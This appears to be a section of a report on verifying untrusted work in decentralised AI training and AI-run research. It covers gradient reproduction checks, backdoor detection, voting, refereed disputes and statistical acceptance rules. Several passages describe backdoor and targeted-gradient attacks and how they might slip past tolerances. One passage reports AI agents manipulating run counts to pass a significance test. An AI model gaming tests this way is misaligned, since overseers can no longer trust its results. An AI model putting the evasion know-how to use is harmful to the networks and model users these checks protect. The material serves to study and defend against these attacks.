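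To set the limits, someone trains honestly for a short while and repeats the work on several types of GPU. They record the largest difference that any GPU produced for each gradient entry, then take percentiles of these values. They do the same for relative differences, which are the differences divided by the size of the gradient. They multiply all the percentiles by three for safety, and the results are the limits. An interval passes only if every percentile, absolute and relative, is within its limit.

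Su and colleagues calibrated the limits on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They used a language model, a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. To measure the false rejection rate (the share of honest work that the check rejects), they set limits from the first 100 steps of a run and tested the next 3,000. At most 0.433% of the honest steps failed, even without the safety factor.

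They also tested whether limits from one kind of training would work for another, this time with the safety factor. Switching the reproducer's GPU caused no false rejections in 1,000 intervals, and changing the length of the texts or the layers being trained caused at most one. Changing the dataset caused the most. Limits set while training on mathematics problems rejected 11 of 1,000 honest intervals when the model was training on general instructions, though the reverse change caused no false rejections.

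These rates apply to a single interval, and the errors add up. One setting that Su and colleagues recommend checks 25 intervals of a long run and rejects the whole job if any of them fails. At 1.1% per interval, an honest contributor facing one reproducer would fail with probability

$$1 - 0.989^{25} \approx 0.24$$

and would lose its pay and part of its deposit. A network that used this check would be wise to set new limits whenever the data changed.

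In the attacks, contributors skipped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, switched to 16-bit numbers or slightly altered the data, for instance by changing one word fragment. OVIG caught every case. On average, the differences exceeded the limits by a factor of between about 700 and two million, so a much cruder check might have caught them too.

Su and colleagues also ran a harder test, with an attacker who knew the limits. They picked the 100 examples that a model got right by the narrowest margins. The attacker then added to each gradient a push towards the wrong answer, as strong as the check would permit. With no check, the attack changed the answers to 86% of these examples in the language model Qwen3-4B and to all of them in the two classifiers. With OVIG it changed none, and the permitted push was about a millionth as strong as the ordinary gradient for the wrong answer.

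They also showed that a benchmark is no substitute for the check. In a separate run without it, an attacker changed all ten of the image classifier's answers that it targeted, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

### Comparing what the models do

The remaining approach compares the behaviour of the resulting models rather than the details of the calculation. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such scheme, RTTD ("replicate training to detect"), designed for a customer that rents servers from several cloud companies and has little computing power of its own.

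The customer divides a training run of $T$ steps into sub-runs of $k$ steps. One server, the primary, does the whole run. For $m$ randomly chosen sub-runs, the customer sends the same starting weights to all $n$ servers, and each returns a trained model. If an attacker needs to tamper with only one step, the chance that this step falls in a repeated sub-run is $mk/T$.

The servers don't share a seed, and each shuffles and alters the training images in its own way, so their models differ by much more than rounding error. RTTD therefore requires less disclosure than a strict re-run, because nobody has to reveal the batch order or the seed, though every server still gets the data. However, the check has to detect a backdoor among larger honest differences between the models.

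RTTD usually measures the difference between two models with a method called Zest. Zest hides various parts of some reference inputs and records how the model's answers change. It uses these changes to work out how much each part matters to the model, then combines the results into a signature. Models that rely on the same features have similar signatures, even if their weights differ.

Suppose a customer receives one model from each of 16 servers and assumes that at least half the servers are honest. There are 120 pairs of models, and if exactly eight servers are honest, 28 of those pairs contain two honest models. Honest models should all be about equally far apart, while backdoored models should differ from the honest ones and from each other by varying amounts. So the customer sorts the 120 distances and looks for the 28 consecutive values with the smallest spread.

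The customer then examines the 15 distances between the primary server's model and the others. If the primary is honest, seven of these distances should resemble the tight group. The customer checks this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how plausible it is that two sets of numbers came from the same source, and treats the primary as malicious if the probability is below 1%. The same test works for any of the other servers.

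All this assumes that the malicious servers don't collude and that no two of them plant the same backdoor.

Jia and colleagues ran the test 15 times with eight honest servers and eight malicious ones, and each malicious server planted a different kind of backdoor. RTTD classified servers correctly in 239 of 240 cases (99.6%). It caught every malicious server and wrongly rejected one honest server early in training, when models change quickly. If the starting model already contained a backdoor, RTTD did not flag the honest servers that continued to train it. That is fair to the servers, but it also means that later checks won't detect a backdoor introduced during an unchecked sub-run.

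The method needs at least six honest servers to stay above 95% accuracy, however many servers there are in total, because the statistical test has too little data with fewer, so a committee of five is too small. For small groups, the researchers used a simpler rule that flags outliers. It made no errors in their trials, but they chose its threshold from their own results and don't claim it would work elsewhere. RTTD also became unreliable when they raised the learning rate tenfold, because the honest models then moved too far apart to form a tight group.

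### Conflicting claims about robustness

Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how RTTD worked. When the check compared weights, an attacker could get past it by training with a low learning rate, which kept the backdoored model close to the honest ones. This did not work when the check used Zest. The researchers then let attackers train a clean model and make the backdoored one imitate it on the kinds of inputs that Zest uses. This brought the two models closer together, but never as close as two honest models, even when the attackers knew the exact reference inputs.

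Su and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion after testing their targeted attack on Qwen3-4B against RTTD, Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data. For each check, they found the strongest version of the attack that would pass.

Proof-of-Training-Data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. As Su and colleagues describe it, the checker subtracts the loss on a training example from the average loss on data that the model has never seen. This memorisation score should rise during the stretch of training that supposedly used the example. If the scores of too many declared examples fall or barely rise, the contributor probably used something else. The check takes little computation because nobody repeats the training, but it can miss a contributor who uses all of the declared data and also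 adds something harmful.

| Check | Strongest push that passed (rough size) | Chosen answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Data | 1 | 86% |
| RTTD | 0.1 | 64% |
| Proof-of-Learning, comparing every step | 0.0001 | 0% |
| OVIG, comparing every step | 0.000001 | 0% |

The attack succeeded as often against Proof-of-Training-Data as it did with no check. Proof-of-Learning did well when the reproducer compared every step, except in the image classifier, where the attack still changed 60% of the chosen answers. The distance between honest runs grows with the interval between comparisons, so the tolerance has to grow too. With intervals of 2,000 steps, the attack changed every chosen answer in Qwen3-4B. OVIG stopped the attack at every interval length in all three models that Su and colleagues tested.

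Su and colleagues' results don't show that Jia and colleagues were wrong about RTTD. Su and colleagues built simplified versions of the rival checks rather than reproducing the full systems, and they tested RTTD on a model that generates text. Jia and colleagues had said that Zest suits only classification and that no suitable measure yet existed for generative models. The attacks also had different aims. A backdoor has to work on any input that contains the trigger, so it changes the model's behaviour fairly broadly. Changing a few answers on which the model was already nearly undecided takes a far smaller change, which a measure of overall behaviour could easily miss. RTTD may therefore be good at catching backdoors in classifiers but poor at catching small, precise changes.

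OVIG has the stronger results, but they come from its own designers, and Proof-of-Learning also looked safe until other people attacked it. The attacker in the OVIG tests could choose how hard to push, but always pushed along the gradient for the wrong answer. It did not look for changes that the check would miss, and the formula $ad$ suggests that there are some. If the loss is flat in some direction, $a$ is zero, and the gradients match however far apart the weights are along it. A change that matters only when a trigger is present might have little effect on the gradients for an ordinary batch. Nobody has shown that this works against OVIG, and the tiny push it permitted in the tests suggests that its tolerance is small. Su and colleagues say that they aim to catch only deviations that are visible in the gradients.

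A narrow change might also go undetected if the reproducer saves time by comparing only a random sample of the gradient entries, 200,000 out of about 25 million. Sampling barely affects most of the percentiles, but each entry has less than a 1% chance of being included, so the sample would usually miss a change confined to a handful of entries.

Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimiser's state. In the momentum example, a contributor who saved a false memory of 1.0 for some weight would shift that weight in the next interval. A reproducer who loaded the same false memory would get the same shift, so the two runs would agree. OVIG requires the reproducer to compare the optimiser's state at the end of each interval, but they did not test how well this comparison stops a deliberate attack on that state. Their tests of reused limits all used plain gradient descent, which has no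 memory to falsify.

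## Settling disagreements by vote or by referee

A reproducer's result that falls outside the tolerance shows only that two nodes disagree. The contributor may have cheated, but the reproducer may have made a mistake or may be lying to block an honest update. The network can give the same work to more nodes and count their answers. It can also find the first step where the two runs differ and check only that step, so that one honest node can win against any number of dishonest ones.

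### Voting

Volunteer computing projects such as SETI@home run on software called BOINC, which can check results by vote. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) reports about 700,000 devices in such projects, all owned by people the scientists don't know. The project's server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. If they don't, it sends the job to more computers, one at a time, until enough results agree (the quorum) or it reaches a limit on the number of copies. One of the agreeing results becomes the official one. If another result arrives later, BOINC compares it with the official one to decide whether the volunteer gets credit.

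With a quorum of two, the first answer to receive two votes wins. This works very well against broken computers, because they rarely make the same mistake twice between them. Colluding nodes, however, can all send the same wrong answer, so any majority vote that might include them needs most of the voters to be honest. If the voters are drawn at random, how often that happens depends on how many nodes the attackers control.

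Rounding makes votes harder to count. BOINC lets each project write its own test of whether two results agree within a tolerance, but two results that each agree with a third may not agree with each other. If the tolerance is 1 and three computers return 10.0, 10.8 and 11.6, then 10.8 agrees with both of the other results, but those two differ by 1.6. All three computers may be honest, yet if 10.0 becomes the official result, the computer that returned 11.6 gets no credit.

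A tolerance is little use in simulations where tiny differences grow into large ones. For these, BOINC sorts computers into classes whose members produce identical results. After sending a job to one computer, the server sends further copies only to computers in the same class, so it can require an exact match. BOINC's *Homogeneous Redundancy* describes a coarse grouping with about 15 classes, based on operating system and processor family, and a finer one with about 80. It also notes that the classes no longer reflect current processors.

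A training network could group nodes by GPU type, since Srivastava and colleagues got the same model every time they repeated a run on one type of GPU. However, a contributor's choice of GPU would then determine who could check its work. A contributor with a rare type would have few possible reproducers and might own most of them.

Doing every job twice halves a project's capacity, so BOINC checks computers with a good record less often. The server counts how many results in a row each computer has had confirmed, with a separate count for each version of the program because some computers are reliable on their main processor but not on their GPU. Once a count passes a threshold, the server repeats only some of the computer's jobs for that version, and the share falls towards zero as the count grows.

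Anderson writes that this keeps the rate of wrong results low even when some volunteers are malicious. That is good enough for a search through telescope data, where a wrong result spoils only one job, but in training a single bad update can damage the model. As with Gauntlet's rankings, a contributor can behave well until the checks become rare and then submit a bad update.

BOINC also has central servers to count the votes. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) explains that BOINC's designers assumed anything might be unreliable except the project's own central servers. A decentralised network has no such server, so its nodes have to record and count the votes themselves, usually on a shared ledger.

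### Finding the step where two runs part

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, described refereed delegation, which does not need an honest majority. A client with a weak computer gives the same computation to several servers and is sure to learn the right answer if even one of them is honest. If two servers' runs begin in the same state and end in different states, there must be a step that both runs begin in the same state and end in different ones. At least one of the servers must have done that step wrongly, so a referee only has to check that step.

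*VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) applies the method to computations on Bitcoin's ledger and describes how the client finds the step. The client asks both servers for their state halfway through the computation. If the states match, it searches the second half, and otherwise the first. It keeps halving the stretch until one step is left.

Suppose the task is to double a number eight times, starting from 1. An honest server answers 256 and a dishonest one answers 260. After step 4 both report 16, so the client checks a later step. After step 6 they report 64 and 65, so it checks an earlier one. After step 5 both report 32. The dispute is now about step 6 alone, and the client doubles 32 to see which server is right. It needed three questions for eight steps, and would need about 20 for a million.

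For a large computation, the servers send hashes of their states, which commit them to their answers. The client always keeps one point where the servers agree and a later point where they differ, and narrows the gap until the two points are one step apart. This works even if the dishonest server invents intermediate states or returns to the honest values for a while. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), includes a prototype called Quin that used this method on ordinary Windows programs.

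### Verde's two phases

Verde, the protocol by Arun and colleagues, adapts this method to neural networks. The state of a large model takes up many gigabytes, so hashing it after every step would take too long. The parties therefore save and hash checkpoints at wide intervals during training and produce the ones in between only if there is a dispute.

Say a contributor and a reproducer have each trained for 8,000 steps and ended with different weights. Each sends the referee 20 hashes per round, and the referee looks for the first one that differs. The search might go like this:

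| Round | Steps between hashes | Last match | First difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | step 5,200 | step 5,600 |
| 2 | 20 | step 5,320 | step 5,340 |
| 3 | 1 | step 5,326 | step 5,327 |

For the first round, the parties use hashes of the checkpoints they saved during training. Before the second, each party returns to its checkpoint at step 5,200 and repeats 400 steps, hashing the state after every twentieth step. Before the third, each repeats 20 steps and hashes the state after every step. At the end of this first phase, the parties agree on the state after step 5,326 but disagree about step 5,327. Halving the disputed range each round would have taken about 13 rounds instead of three.

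In the second phase, the parties repeat step 5,327 and record every operation in it, such as each matrix multiplication. Each party has then repeated 400 + 20 + 1 = 421 steps, or 5.3% of the run. Each record contains the operation's name, where its inputs come from, where its outputs go, and hashes of those inputs and outputs. The parties send the referee the hashes of their records in a fixed order, and the referee finds the first pair that differs.

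The two phases are linked so that a party cannot change its records between them. A checkpoint's hash in the first phase is the root of a Merkle tree built from these records. To build the tree, a party hashes the records, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash, the root, is left. The referee recomputes the root from the second-phase list and checks that it matches the one the party sent earlier.

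Both parties now show the referee their full record of the disputed operation. What happens next depends on where the records differ:

- If they name different operations or connections, the referee compares them with the published model.
- If they have different inputs, the referee traces where the input came from. When it is a weight from the starting checkpoint, the honest party can prove this with a short chain of hashes from the Merkle tree, and the other party can't. When it came from an earlier operation, both parties have already agreed on that operation's output.
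- If the inputs match but the outputs differ, the referee obtains the inputs and performs the operation itself.

Only the last case requires the referee to do any neural network arithmetic, and the amount is small. Arun and colleagues say that the largest operation in most transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, can be split into parts that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. The referee could therefore be an ordinary computer that isn't powerful enough to train the model.

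### What one honest party guarantees

If at least one party is honest, Verde's referee accepts that party's result and proves every different result wrong. The number of dishonest parties doesn't matter, even if they all work together. For a committee of five, this compares with a majority vote as follows:

| Committee | Majority vote | Referee |
|---|---|---|
| Three honest, two dishonest | accepts the right result | accepts the right result |
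| One honest, four giving the same wrong result | accepts the wrong result | accepts the right result |
| None honest, all giving the same wrong result | accepts the wrong result | accepts the wrong result without a dispute |
| None honest, all giving different wrong results | accepts nothing | proves four wrong and accepts the fifth |

The last two rows show that the guarantee does not hold when every committee member is dishonest. A referee acts only when somebody disagrees, so the members can pass a bad update by agreeing on it. If they disagree, the referee still ends up with a wrong result, because it has nothing correct to compare the last claim with.

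The parties can also agree on a wrong result by accident. Arun and colleagues say that the parties should be unlikely to suffer related faults, such as those caused by all renting machines in the same data centre. Two honest nodes with the same software bug would make the same mistake, and neither would object.

A referee also makes it practical for a network that holds updates to require unanimity. Under a simple unanimous vote, one dishonest reproducer can block every honest update. With a referee, that reproducer loses the dispute and can only delay the update while the search goes on. However, the network must let each honest party argue its own case. Arun and colleagues merge parties who give the same answer, but a saboteur could submit the right answer, end up representing the group and then lose on purpose.

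In their announcement of Verde, Arun and colleagues suggest that the referee could be a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) or a jury of verifiers. Programs on the Ethereum blockchain have no built-in support for the fractional numbers that neural networks use, and the Verde paper leaves that problem to later work. A jury could do the arithmetic easily, but most of its members would have to be honest. That is still an improvement on an ordinary vote, because the jury repeats one operation instead of a whole training run and so could be much larger.

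*Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the idea from checking calculations to judging how good a model is. It shows that a learner can assess models more accurately and efficiently by questioning two competing experts, provided that one of them is honest.

### Why honest results must match exactly

Verde works only if honest nodes produce outputs that match bit for bit. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the same requirement in other protocols that accept a result unless someone disputes it.

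Suppose the contributor in the example did cheat at step 5,327, but the honest reproducer has a different type of GPU. Rounding would probably make their hashes differ from the first step onwards. The first phase would then point to step 1, and the second to the first operation that the two machines rounded differently. The referee would rule against whichever party's rounding differed from its own, so the honest reproducer could lose, and the referee would never check step 5,327.

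This is why Verde depends on the RepOps library, whose first version worked only on single GPUs. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed that limit in *OPEN-1B*. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 GPUs in a way that lets anyone repeat a step on one ordinary computer, including a recent Mac, and get exactly the same bits.

The team also fixed the order in which the GPUs combine their gradients, and made the sequence of training examples independent of the number of GPUs. The computer checking a step does each GPU's share of the work in turn, then adds up the gradients in the same order as the cluster did. The team published a hash for every step, so an auditor who gets a different result can identify the disputed step without searching for it.

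Making the run exactly repeatable made training about five times slower than with standard software, and the run took place on a single company's cluster. It shows that training on many GPUs can be reproduced exactly, but all contributors in an open network would have to adopt the same software and accept the slower speed.

### Refereeing with a tolerance

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, let nodes keep their usual GPU software and built a referee that accepts small differences. They tested it on trained models answering questions. One node runs the model and posts the answer, which becomes final unless somebody challenges it in time. The model's owner publishes beforehand how large a difference is allowed for each operation. As in OVIG, these limits come from comparing honest runs on several types of GPU and multiplying the differences by three.

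A challenger who gets a result outside the limits can start a dispute. The first node divides the calculation into slices, and the challenger picks the first slice whose output is outside the limits. They repeat this with the chosen slice until one operation is left. For BERT-large, an older language model, this took about 11 rounds with two slices at a time and about three with twelve. A party that misses a deadline loses the round, so an honest challenger has to stay online.

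By this stage, both parties have accepted the same inputs to the operation, so honest outputs can differ only by the rounding within it. The referee can work out the largest difference that rounding could cause. For a sum of $n$ numbers, the computed total $\hat{s}$ and the exact total $s$ satisfy

$$|\hat{s} - s| \le \gamma_{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1 - ku}$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error from rounding once, about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. If a GPU adds 1,001 numbers of about size 1, the total can be wrong by up to 0.06. In practice, many of the errors cancel out. A second formula allows for this and gives a limit of about 0.0075, which honest sums should respect at least 99.93% of the time.

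Anyone can calculate these limits, so applying them doesn't require an honest majority. Unfortunately, they leave a cheat some room. Yao and colleagues simulated attackers who made small changes to a model's intermediate results in order to change its answer. For each model, they grouped the attacks by how far the chosen answer was from winning. The success rates below are for the group in which the attack worked best:

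| Limit on each operation | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case formula | 58.6% | 12.6% |
| Formula allowing for cancellation | 0% | 2.4% |
| Measured on real GPUs | 0% | 0% |

In tests, the measured limits stopped every attack, and none of the 1,000 honest runs on each model led to a dispute. But these limits describe how real GPUs behave, so TAO applies them by having a committee repeat the operation on its own machines and vote. A lone honest challenger can still narrow the dispute to one operation, but when the cheating is small enough to satisfy the formula, the challenger wins only if most of the committee is honest.

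These tests covered single passes through finished models. In training, a contributor could use the permitted margin at each of 8,000 steps, and the results don't show how far that could move a model.

A tolerance can also lead the referee to punish honest nodes, which makes it harder to set a fine. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, assume that the parties simply want to maximise their own payoff, and Yao and colleagues reason about fines in the same way. If honest work costs $C$, cheating costs $C'$, the network catches a cheat with probability $d$ and it wrongly fines an honest node with probability $e$, then honesty pays better only if

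$$\text{fine} > \frac{C - C'}{d - e}$$

Suppose honest work costs 10 coins, cheating costs 2 and the network catches 5% of cheats. If honest results always match exactly, $e$ is zero and any fine above 160 coins is enough to deter cheating. If the network wrongly fines 1% of honest jobs, the fine has to exceed 200 coins, and honest nodes lose an average of more than 2 coins per job. If it wrongly fines 5%, no fine is large enough, because honest nodes pay it as often as cheats.

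## Reproducing a claimed improvement

The checks described so far establish whether a contributor did the calculation it declared. When someone proposes a change to the training code, reproducers also need to find out whether the change helps, which takes replication, not just a re-run. They train with both the old code and the new, using several seeds, and test whether the difference is bigger than chance would produce.

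### Many attempts to find, few to check

In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program that lets an AI agent improve the code for training a small language model. The agent edits the code, trains a model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the score improves. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that made training faster.

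Karpathy then wanted to open the search to strangers. In *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* (2026), an episode of the podcast No Priors, he compared such a system to a blockchain with commits (saved changes to code) instead of blocks. Someone might have to try 10,000 ideas to find a commit that helps, but others would only have to check the one that worked. A pool of trusted workers would verify what a pool of untrusted workers found. He likened this to Folding@home, whose volunteers' computers search for low-energy shapes of proteins, which are hard to find but easy for anyone to confirm.

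Checking a training improvement is harder than this comparison suggests, because a training score changes with the seed, whereas the energy of a given shape is a single calculation with a single answer. Suppose a fair test takes eight runs with the old code and eight with the new. Karpathy's agent needed about 35 experiments for each improvement, so testing one would take almost half as many runs as finding it. If five reproducers each ran the full test, they would train 80 models to confirm an improvement that took about 35 to find. Checking takes little compute relative to discovery when improvements are much rarer than this, or when the reproducers split the runs between them.

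Karpathy's plan also relies on trusted verifiers, which an open network doesn't have. He called running code from strangers "very sketchy", since the code could do anything to the computer that runs it, so the reproducers have to isolate it from the rest of their machines.

### What autoresearch@home checked

A public version of the search, autoresearch@home, had started nine days before the episode came out. At its launch, austinbaggio (2026) explained in *Autoresearch_at_home* that each volunteer's agent reads the best result so far, edits the training file, runs the experiment on the volunteer's GPU and publishes the outcome. The score is the loss in bits per byte on validation text, which the model doesn't train on, and lower is better. If an agent beats the best score, its code becomes the new baseline for every other agent.

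When a reader in the launch discussion asked about verification, austinbaggio (2026), in *Show HN*, replied that anyone could reproduce a score from the published source code and that this already solved the hard part of the problem. But neither the launch post nor the discussion describes anyone repeating a run before other agents adopt it. Another reader reported that the links to the code changes led to missing pages. On this evidence, agents could build on a result before anyone had reproduced it.

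The reply also described the scores as deterministic, which is doubtful for runs that last a fixed five minutes. A fast GPU completes more training steps in that time than a slow one, so the same code can score differently on the two. The volunteers' machines included a rented GPU and an old gaming PC.

*630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights*, a secondhand summary from Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, gives figures for Karpathy's own two-day run (276 experiments and 29 improvements) that differ from Fortune's. It describes over 80 agents working on the project within four days, some of which began checking without being assigned to. One agent trained with 100 different seeds and found that the seed alone changed the score by about 0.002 bits per byte, so many of the claimed gains might be noise.

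The same summary reports a combined gain of about 0.004 from three changes to the model's initialisation. If 0.002 is the standard deviation between seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.002 × √2, or about 0.0028. If the new code were no better than the old, it would still appear better by 0.004 or more about 8% of the time. The agents also got a gain of 0.007 by halving the batch size and taking twice as many steps, and a gain that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The second claim is much more believable, though both would need more runs to settle.

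### How lucky runs become records

These percentages apply to a change that someone picked in advance and tried once. An agent that tries a hundred changes and reports the best has also selected for luck. If none of the hundred has any effect, the best score will still be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. With a standard deviation of 0.002, that looks like a gain of 0.005.

A lucky score does further harm once it becomes the baseline. Say the current code averages 0.980, where lower is better, and a worthless edit happens to score 0.975. The network adopts the edit and makes 0.975 the new baseline. Another contributor then finds a real improvement of 0.003, which averages 0.977. A single run of the improved code beats 0.975 only about 16% of the time, so the network will probably reject it. The network can avoid this by running the adopted code again with new seeds and using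 that result as the baseline.

*Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that some gains from one session of Karpathy's experiments did not appear in the next, and quotes him as saying, "These things are fragile."

### Proof of Autoresearch

*Proof of Autoresearch* presents a prototype by claudlos that adds a check autoresearch@home lacked: the network pays contributors, called miners, for an improvement only after validators have repeated the experiment. The prototype follows up a question from the cryptographer Wei Dai about whether a proof of useful work could be built on autoresearch. It borrows the roles of miner and validator from Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards machine-learning work.

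Each research task specifies which files miners may edit. They may not edit the code that calculates the score, because otherwise they could improve the score by changing how the program measures it. The task also has a baseline score for each class of hardware to account for differences in GPU speed.

A miner who finds an improvement prepares five items of evidence, namely the code change, the settings, a description of the software environment, the training log and the scores. It hashes each of them. Before revealing the change, it publishes a commitment:

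$$\text{commitment} = H(\text{hash of the change} + \text{salt} + \text{task name})$$

$H$ is a hash function, and the salt is a random string that stops others from testing guesses about the change. Including the task name prevents the miner from using one commitment to claim a reward against another task's baseline.

The validators download the evidence, check the hashes and repeat the experiment five times. The change earns a reward only if:

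- the repeated runs show a gain,
- the gain exceeds a set minimum,
- a significance test finds that luck is an unlikely explanation, and
- the gain is close to the one the miner claimed.

With enough runs, even a trivial improvement becomes statistically significant, and adopting it may not be worth the trouble. Requiring a minimum gain excludes such improvements, but a single lucky run can exceed the minimum, so a significance test is needed too. OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest for small language models also uses both. Under the rules in *Record submissions*, a new record must improve the loss by at least 0.005 nats (the usual unit of loss), and the contestant must show that such a result would arise by luck less than 1% of the time.

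Proof of Autoresearch tests significance with a paired bootstrap. In the simplest form of this test, each pair consists of one run with the old code and one with the new, and the validator records the difference. If five pairs give differences of 4, 3, 3, 1 and −1 thousandths, the average gain is 2 thousandths. The validator then draws five of these differences at random, allowing repeats, and averages them, repeating this thousands of times. About 1% of the averages are zero or below, which looks like strong evidence of an improvement.

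With only five pairs, though, this form of the test understates the chance of luck. The standard $t$-test, which allows for the small sample, gives about 4% for the same numbers. The bootstrap can be further off when all five differences are positive, because every possible draw then has a positive average and the calculated chance of luck is zero. A worthless change has a 1 in 32 chance of producing five positive differences, so about 3% of worthless changes would pass this form of the test however strict the threshold. The minimum gain requirement would reject some of them, since lucky differences tend to be small.

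Nobody has tried the scheme in practice. The end-to-end demonstration is mocked and needs no GPU, so it shows that the parts of the program fit together but not that validators could repeat real training. claudlos had not launched a live network, even a test one, and lists repeated runs on real GPUs, the cost of mining and any sustained series of confirmed discoveries as unproven.

### Eight runs and a margin

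Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) reports how a stricter acceptance rule worked on real experiments. The AI company had AI agents compete in the nanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a language model of 124 million weights to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. This version of the contest fixes the model and the data, and contestants change only the optimiser and related settings such as the learning rate, according to an earlier Prime Intellect study. The new study covered 153 attempts by 18 AI models, and some attempts lasted more than a week on eight GPUs.

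To claim a record, an agent runs a script that trains its recipe once on each of eight seeds that the agent can't change. The script saves the exact source code and all eight losses. A separate program, which the agent can't edit, accepts the claim if the average loss is below 3.27859. The small margin below 3.28 means that a claim would pass by luck alone about one time in a thousand.

The size of the margin indicates how noisy the training is. An average of eight runs varies by $\sigma/\sqrt{8}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one run. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below its average one time in a thousand, so

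$$3.09 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 3.28 - 3.27859 = 0.00141$$

and $\sigma$ is about 0.0013. The same arithmetic gives the chance that a recipe passes:

| Recipe's true average loss | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3.2800 | 0.1% |
| 3.2790 | 18% |
| 3.2785 | 58% |
| 3.2780 | 90% |

The rule therefore rejects many recipes that do reach the target, so a contributor who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to train for longer. The public leaderboard had accepted the standard baseline at 3,250 steps, but the same recipe needed 3,290 under Prime Intellect's rule. This difference can distort comparisons between records. The best recipe from the AI model GPT-5.5 took 3,234 steps, which is 56 fewer than the baseline under the same rule but only 16 fewer than the leaderboard's figure.

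The rule fixes the number of runs because agents in Prime Intellect's earlier experiments had manipulated that number to pass the statistical test. Letting contributors add runs and stop whenever the average looks good raises the chance of a false success. A test with a 5% false-positive rate will give a false success about 19% of the time if a contributor applies it after each of ten equal batches of runs and stops at the first success. Running the script and the checking program outside the agent's control also removes the need to trust contributors to check their own results. *Leaderboard*, a shared table of speedrun results, relies on that trust, because under its instructions contributors confirm the significance of their own results and add their own rows.

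Even so, passing shows only that the recipe reaches 3.28 on average, not that it beats the previous record. Suppose the current record-holder's recipe has a true average of 3.2782 and cutting ten steps would raise this to 3.2785. A contributor who changes only the number of steps then has a 58% chance of setting a new record. To find out whether a new optimiser is better, the reproducers should train the old and new recipes for the same number of steps and compare their losses.

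### Two thousand worthless claims

One false acceptance in a thousand sounds safe, but AI agents can produce a great many claims. Autoresearch@home ran over 2,000 experiments in four days. Suppose a network receives 2,000 worthless claims, each for a recipe whose true average is exactly 3.28, and applies Prime Intellect's rule to all of them. It should expect 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 false acceptances. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one is

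$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{2000} \approx 0.86$$

or 86%. A network can keep this risk down by making the rule stricter as the number of claims grows. To have only a 5% chance of any false acceptance among 2,000, it would need to limit each claim's chance to about 1 in 40,000. With the same margin, this takes 14 runs per claim instead of eight.

Retesting only the claims that pass takes less computation, because the network does extra runs for only a few claims. If the second test uses new seeds, a worthless claim passes both tests about one time in a million. A real improvement must also pass both, so one with a 90% chance of passing each test has an 81% chance of passing both.

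The network also has to count the claims that fail. If a contributor makes a thousand private attempts and submits only the best, other participants can't tell how much selection has taken place. The contributor's own runs are therefore poor evidence, even if they are genuine, and reproducers should judge the claim on runs that weren't used to choose it.

### Fixed seeds and fresh ones

Fixed seeds, such as the eight in Prime Intellect's script, prevent a contributor from searching for a lucky set and give everybody the same test. But an agent that tries many recipes on the same eight seeds may find one that happens to do well on them. Errors on fixed seeds also tend to occur together. If the eight seeds give most recipes unusually good results, many worthless claims may pass, and otherwise hardly any will. The expected number of false acceptances among 2,000 is still two, but the chance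 of at least one is no longer 86%.

Fresh seeds avoid both problems if the network draws them after the contributor has committed to the code, as with the random draws that choose which stretches of training to repeat. A contributor could still resubmit a worthless change until it passed by chance, which would take about 1,000 submissions under Prime Intellect's rule. Allowing one test per version of the code doesn't prevent this, because a trivial edit creates a new version. A fee for each submission would make repeated attempts expensive.

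Using the same seeds for the old and new code makes the comparison more precise, since some of the luck affects both equally. If one run has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two codes' results on the same seed have correlation $\rho$, the difference between them has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If the scores of two recipes trained on the same seed have a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation of the difference between them is half what it would be with unrelated seeds, so reproducers need only a quarter as many pairs for the same precision. A shared seed doesn't remove all the noise, because rounding differs between runs on GPUs. The instructions to Prime Intellect's agents did not mention this remaining noise, but in 42 of about 100 attempts the agent discovered it by training the same recipe twice on the same seed. It was much smaller than the noise between seeds,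 so several of the agents rebuilt their tests around shared seeds.

A network can combine the advantages by drawing fresh seeds for each claim and running both versions of the code on them, but it must then retrain the old version each time. Pairing also helps less when a change alters the order in which the program uses its random numbers, because the same seed may then produce different starting weights.

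### Gains that do not carry over

A gain can pass all these tests and still be too narrow to be useful. If agents try thousands of changes and keep whatever lowers the loss on one validation set, they may gradually fit the code to that text. Rerunning with new seeds doesn't fix this, because the text stays the same. In a benchmark for AI agents, Bespoke Labs hides a second set of test scores from the agent and looks for gains that appear on the validation data but not on the hidden data. Such data would be hard to keep secret in an open network, since any reproducer could leak it. The network could instead draw new test text after the contributor commits to the code.

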